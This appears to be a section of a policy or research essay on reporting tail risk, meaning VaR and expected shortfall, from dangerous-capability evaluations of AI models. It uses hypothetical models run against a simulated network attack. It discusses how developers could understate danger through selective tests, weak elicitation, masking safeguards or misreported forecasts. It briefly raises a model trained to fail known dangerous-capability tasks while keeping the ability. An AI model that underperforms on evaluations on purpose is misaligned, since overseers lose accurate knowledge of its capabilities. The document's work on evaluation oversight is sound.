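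Some frameworks put numbers on severity. xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI's defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None gives the probability of such harm that the company would accept. No framework sets a measurable limit for safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

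Adding a probability would turn these statements into limits on a tail. For example, allowing at most a 1% chance per year of more than $1 billion in damage would limit VaR at level 0.99 to $1 billion, but the company would need a separate limit on ES.

Stelling and colleagues would like tolerances expressed as severity multiplied by probability, but that product alone would not describe the tail either. A 10% chance of $1 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of $100 billion both give a product of $100 million. At level 0.99, ES is $1 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

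## What a joint tail report should contain and how to compare two

A reader with tail reports on two models may want to know which model is more dangerous, or which developer's forecasts to trust. The first question requires good estimates of the same quantity for both models, while the second requires scoring both developers' forecasts on the same outcomes, using a joint score for the quantile and tail mean.

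### The more dangerous model can have the better forecast

Suppose the developers of two hypothetical models, P and Q, each forecast their own model's VaR and ES at level 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 100. The penalties in the table come from the log score.

| | True VaR and ES | Forecast VaR and ES | Average penalty | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 and 80 | 60 and 80 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
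| Model Q | 40 and 52 | 40 and 42 | 3.98 | 3.95 |

Model P is more dangerous than Model Q, and its developer's forecast is exactly right. Model Q's developer understates ES by 10 points but still gets the lower penalty. The lowest possible average penalty is the logarithm of the true ES, so forecasts for more dangerous models tend to score worse, however good they are. Ranking the two developers by these penalties would put them in the wrong order.

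An evaluator can avoid this by asking both developers to forecast the same model. If each developer will forecast only its own model, the evaluator can score a simple baseline, such as the previous model's figures, on the same outcomes and subtract the baseline's penalty from the developer's. This is less reliable because one baseline may be easier to beat than the other.

### A report template for two models

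Suppose each developer now runs its model 400 times against the same simulated company network. The score is the percentage of the attack's steps that the model completes, rounded to the nearest 20.

| Score | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of Model P | 200 | 120 | 56 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Runs of Model Q | 160 | 160 | 70 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

A joint tail report on these runs could look like this.

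| Field | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and units | Percentage of attack steps completed | Same |
| Reference distribution | Independent attempts at one named network | Same |
| Version and safeguards | Release version, refusals switched off | Same |
| Capability-elicitation effort | Standard hacking tools, 100 million tokens per attempt, two weeks of work on prompts | Same |
| Level | 0.95, fixed before the first run | Same |
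| VaR (95% interval) | 60 (40–60) | 40 (40–40) |
| ES (95% interval) | 80 (68–92) | 52 (44–60) |
| Runs in the tail | 20 of 400, with 10 above VaR | 20 of 400, with 10 above VaR |
| Estimation method | Average of the worst 20 runs | Same |
| Forecast | VaR and ES of the next 400 attempts; log score; baseline is the figures above; registered before the attempts began | None |

Many of these fields overlap with STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. A joint tail report adds the level, the two tail figures and the number of runs in the tail.

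The outcome field should also explain how the developer graded the runs and whether it left any out. In one of STREAM's invented examples, three people grade each answer, and the evaluators exclude the 7% of responses on which the graders cannot agree. Excluding them might hardly change the average, but if the disputed answers were also the most dangerous, it would remove the entire 5% tail.

A reader needs to know which tasks make up the reference distribution and how the developer chose them. STREAM asks developers who run only part of a test to state the size of the full test and how they picked the subset. Leaving out the few tasks on which a model does best could lower its ES a lot.

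Safeguards need a separate line because a refused attempt scores 0, just like a failed one. *SHARP* similarly cautions that low measured harm may reflect refusals instead of safe answers. Testing only the version without safeguards isn't always the cautious choice. McCaslin and colleagues mention two chemical and biological evaluations in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without.

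Effort spent on capability elicitation can change a result as much as the choice of model. In STREAM's example, a model averages 47.3%, with a best run of 68.8%. Better supporting software, more computing time and taking the best of five answers raise the average to 63.7% and the best run to 81.9%. Readers who know the tools, prompts and limits can judge whether a real attacker would do better. If some of those details are dangerous, STREAM lets the developer show them to an independent body, which confirms them in the report.

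A developer who saw the results first could make Model P look better by choosing a lower level. Model P's ES is 28 points above Model Q's at level 0.95, but only 16 points above at 0.9 and 8 points above at 0.8. At 0.9, both models have a VaR of 40.

The intervals and the number of tail runs show how much evidence there is. Model P's VaR could easily have come out as 40, because 94% of its runs scored 40 or less. With 40 runs instead of 400, the tail would contain two runs, and the interval for Model P's ES would stretch from about 41 to the top of the scale.

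The estimation method matters here because many runs have the same score. A developer who averaged all runs at or above VaR would report an ES of 43 for Model Q instead of 52.

A forecast also needs a named score, a baseline and a registration date. The developer should name the score in advance, since consistent scores can rank the same forecasts differently. The baseline should be hard to beat. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores to look better, and a weak baseline would make a forecaster look better in the same way. For banks, Nolde and Ziegel recommend using as the baseline a flexible standard method that does well in a wide range of conditions. The registration date shows that the forecaster did not adjust the forecast or the test once results came in. The developer can register publicly or with a credible third party.

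### Comparing the two tails

Model P averages 16.2 and Model Q 16.6, a difference well within sampling error. But Model P's ES is 28 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 42. Model P also completed the whole attack in ten runs, while Model Q never completed it. On this network and with this amount of effort, Model P is clearly more dangerous in its worst runs.

The interval for the difference is a better guide than whether the two models' intervals overlap. *SHARP* sorts models into tiers by overlap and suggests that users may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable. Suppose each developer had made 200 runs, with scores in the same proportions. Model P's ES interval would start at 62.7 and Model Q's would end at 63.0, so the two models would share a tier. But the interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 49, which still excludes zero.

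Tiers of this kind also give developers an incentive to test less. Fewer runs widen a model's interval, and a wide enough interval will overlap with a much safer model's, so overlap is not evidence that two models are equally safe.

### Scoring two forecasts of Model P

Suppose an outside evaluator will make 400 more attempts with Model P under the same conditions. The developer thinks the ten full completions were partly luck and forecasts a VaR of 40 and an ES of 50. The evaluator expects slightly worse results than before and forecasts 60 and 90. The baseline forecast repeats the figures from the first 400 attempts.

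In the new attempts, 374 runs score 40 or less, 14 score 60 and 12 score 100. This gives a VaR of 60 and an ES of 84.

| Forecaster | VaR | ES | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 | 50 | 4.712 |
| Outside evaluator | 60 | 90 | 4.433 |
| Baseline | 60 | 80 | 4.432 |

The developer's forecast has the lower penalty on each of the 374 runs that score 40 or less, but a much higher penalty on the other 26. With the evaluator's forecast as the benchmark, the test statistic is 1.9, which puts the developer's forecast in the red zone. The quadratic score ranks the three forecasts in the same order.

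The evaluator did no better than the baseline, so these results give no reason to prefer the evaluator's judgement to repeating the last estimate. The comparison does not change how dangerous Model P is. The 800 runs from both batches are now the best evidence of that.

### When two developers' figures are not comparable

Models P and Q were easy to compare because their reports matched in every field up to the level. Reports from two developers will usually differ in several of those fields.

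Differences in level and scale are the easiest to fix, because readers can recompute both figures if each developer publishes how many runs got each score. For Models P and Q, that means six numbers per model. Readers can't work out the ES at 0.95 from a published ES at 0.9 alone.

Differences in safeguards can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model P's developer tests it with safeguards that refuse nine in ten attempts at random, and records each refusal as 0. The worst 5% of all attempts are then the worst half of those that get through, and Model P's ES falls from 80 to 32.4. Model Q, tested without safeguards, has an ES of 52, so it looks more dangerous than Model P. But an attacker who got around the refusals would be using a model with an ES of 80.

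Differences in tasks are the hardest to correct for, because no calculation turns results on one network into results on another. Even the same task can give different results, because evaluations can be highly sensitive to small changes in prompts and setup, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Differences in effort are nearly as hard to correct for, unless both developers publish results at several budgets and some of the budgets match.

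A developer's decision about a model can't replace a figure that readers can compare across models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that when a model crosses a capability threshold, some companies' policies call for stopping release or development, while others call for stronger safeguards. If one company releases its model and another holds back, the difference may come from their policies rather than their models' tails.

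### What a shared test and an outside evaluator would fix

A shared test set removes differences in tasks and scale, and its rules can also set the tail level. Eshra and colleagues compare models on a common set of artificial prompts and say that a well-behaved model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such prompt distribution. That is a good reason to use several shared tests.

A shared, public test will become less informative as developers train for it. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried many variants of a model to find one that does well on a particular benchmark. That evidence concerned general capability, where developers want high scores. On a dangerous-capability test they may want low scores, and a model trained to fail the known tasks could still succeed at others, so keeping some tasks secret would help.

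An outside evaluator can give every model the same tools, budget and attention. But equal budgets do not guarantee equally good capability elicitation, since prompts that work well on one model may work poorly on another. The evaluator also needs similar access to each model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They note that the EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

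One proposal defines three levels of evaluator access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only use the model from outside and gets minimal information about it, while at the highest, the evaluator can examine its inner workings and has comprehensive information. A tail report should state the level of access. If one model has a low ES when tested from outside and another has a high ES when tested with full access, the gap may be due to the difference in access rather than the models.

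Outside evaluators are not always independent, and those who depend on the developer share some of its motives. In many early audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results, according to research cited by Ziosi and colleagues.

### Why a developer might misreport

Under a consistent score, honest reporting is the best strategy only for forecasters who want to minimize their expected penalty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that most real contests give prizes only to the top ranks instead of paying forecasters according to their score. Such contests can encourage forecasters to take big risks.

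For example, suppose Model P's true probabilities match its first 400 runs, and two people forecast its next 20 runs. One reports the true figures of 60 and 80, and the other reports 40 and 50. The understated forecast has an expected penalty 0.21 per run higher. But it has the lower total penalty in 51% of contests, because it wins whenever none of the 20 runs scores above 40, or when one run scores 60 and the rest score 40 or less. If only the winner gets a prize, understating the tail is the slightly better strategy.

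*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule used on Good Judgment Open, a well-known public forecasting site, was not proper. The site's operator also recruited its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of users, which gave users another reason to care about rank.

A developer usually has much more at stake than its score. Suppose it may release Model P only if the model's ES is below 70. If the developer reports an ES of 69 when the correct value is 80, and reports VaR correctly, the expected log penalty rises by only about 0.01 per run. An evaluator would need about 350 new runs for a 50% chance of detecting the understatement with a calibration test. Unless a bad score carries a very large penalty, the developer gains more from releasing the model than it loses on the score.

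Banks have long faced a similar temptation. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. Under-reporting was especially high when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures. The Basel rules created a jump in the benefit of under-reporting, which Begley and colleagues used as further evidence that banks did it to save capital. They did so even though regulators routinely compared their figures with later losses. AI developers don't hold capital against their models' risks, but a company that badly needs a release has a comparable reason to report a low tail.

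A developer can also mislead readers with an accurate forecast, by choosing easy tasks, a small budget or strict safeguards for the test. No scoring function would penalize this, because the forecast is right for the distribution that the developer chose. McCaslin and colleagues compare the danger of flawed or selective evidence to past corporate scandals, including Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests.

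### Which remedies would help

Registering the level, tasks and effort in advance takes little work and stops a developer from picking whichever results look best, but the developer can still register a weak test. Preventing that requires someone else to choose the test. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A standards body or regulator could likewise set the level and the minimum effort for tail reports, though it would have to update them often as models and tools improve.

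Paying forecasters by score instead of rank removes the incentive to gamble. This works best for forecasters with no stake in the release, such as an outside panel. The developer can still publish its own forecast, and a large gap between that and the panel's forecast would show regulators where to look.

A release rule can also give developers a reason to run more tests if it applies to the upper end of the interval for ES. Suppose the limit is 65. With 400 runs, Model Q's upper end is 60 and it passes. With 100 runs and the same estimate, the upper end would be about 67 and it would fail. The rule also needs a minimum number of runs, because a small sample that misses the worst outcomes can have a misleadingly narrow interval. It should leave a further margin for errors that more runs cannot reduce. The safety margin in the EU Code covers such errors, including later gains in capability,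 weak capability elicitation and safeguards that users get around.

Independent testing seems the most important remedy, because the party that benefits from a low figure no longer chooses the test or interprets the results first. Ziosi and colleagues collect several proposals, including pooled or public funding for audits, a list of auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Each has drawbacks. Few organisations currently have the skills and computing power for this work, so a rotation might include only a handful of auditors, and developers worry that deep access could expose their models to theft or misuse.

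### Does a tail figure give false confidence?

Some critics would prefer that developers not publish such figures. Ziosi and colleagues consider false precision a particular danger when people use scores to compare different kinds of risk or to divide up resources. They also stress that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot express risk by themselves. Model P's ES of 80 measures only how much of one simulated attack the model completes in its worst runs, but a reader might mistake it for a measure of expected damage.

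The objection is strongest for estimates of real-world harm, where the tail may depend on a few experts' guesses. It is weaker for repeated runs of a fixed test, because others can redo the measurement. Replacing the number with a word such as "moderate" would leave the uncertainty just as large.

Still, the usual interval can make the problem worse. Model P's interval of 68 to 92 covers only sampling error, not the possibility that better prompts would raise the whole distribution. A developer could show some of this effect by reporting VaR and ES at two or more levels of effort. If doubling the budget raised ES from 80 to 95, readers would learn more from that than from a narrower interval.

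Developers should also round figures to the precision the data support, and leave out ES when the tail has too few runs. With only two or three, a description of each run is more informative than an average with a very wide interval. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, but ten runs in the tail seems a reasonable minimum for publishing an ES estimated directly from the scores. Below that, the developer can list the worst results, describe what the model did in each, and say that it has too little data to estimate the tail mean.
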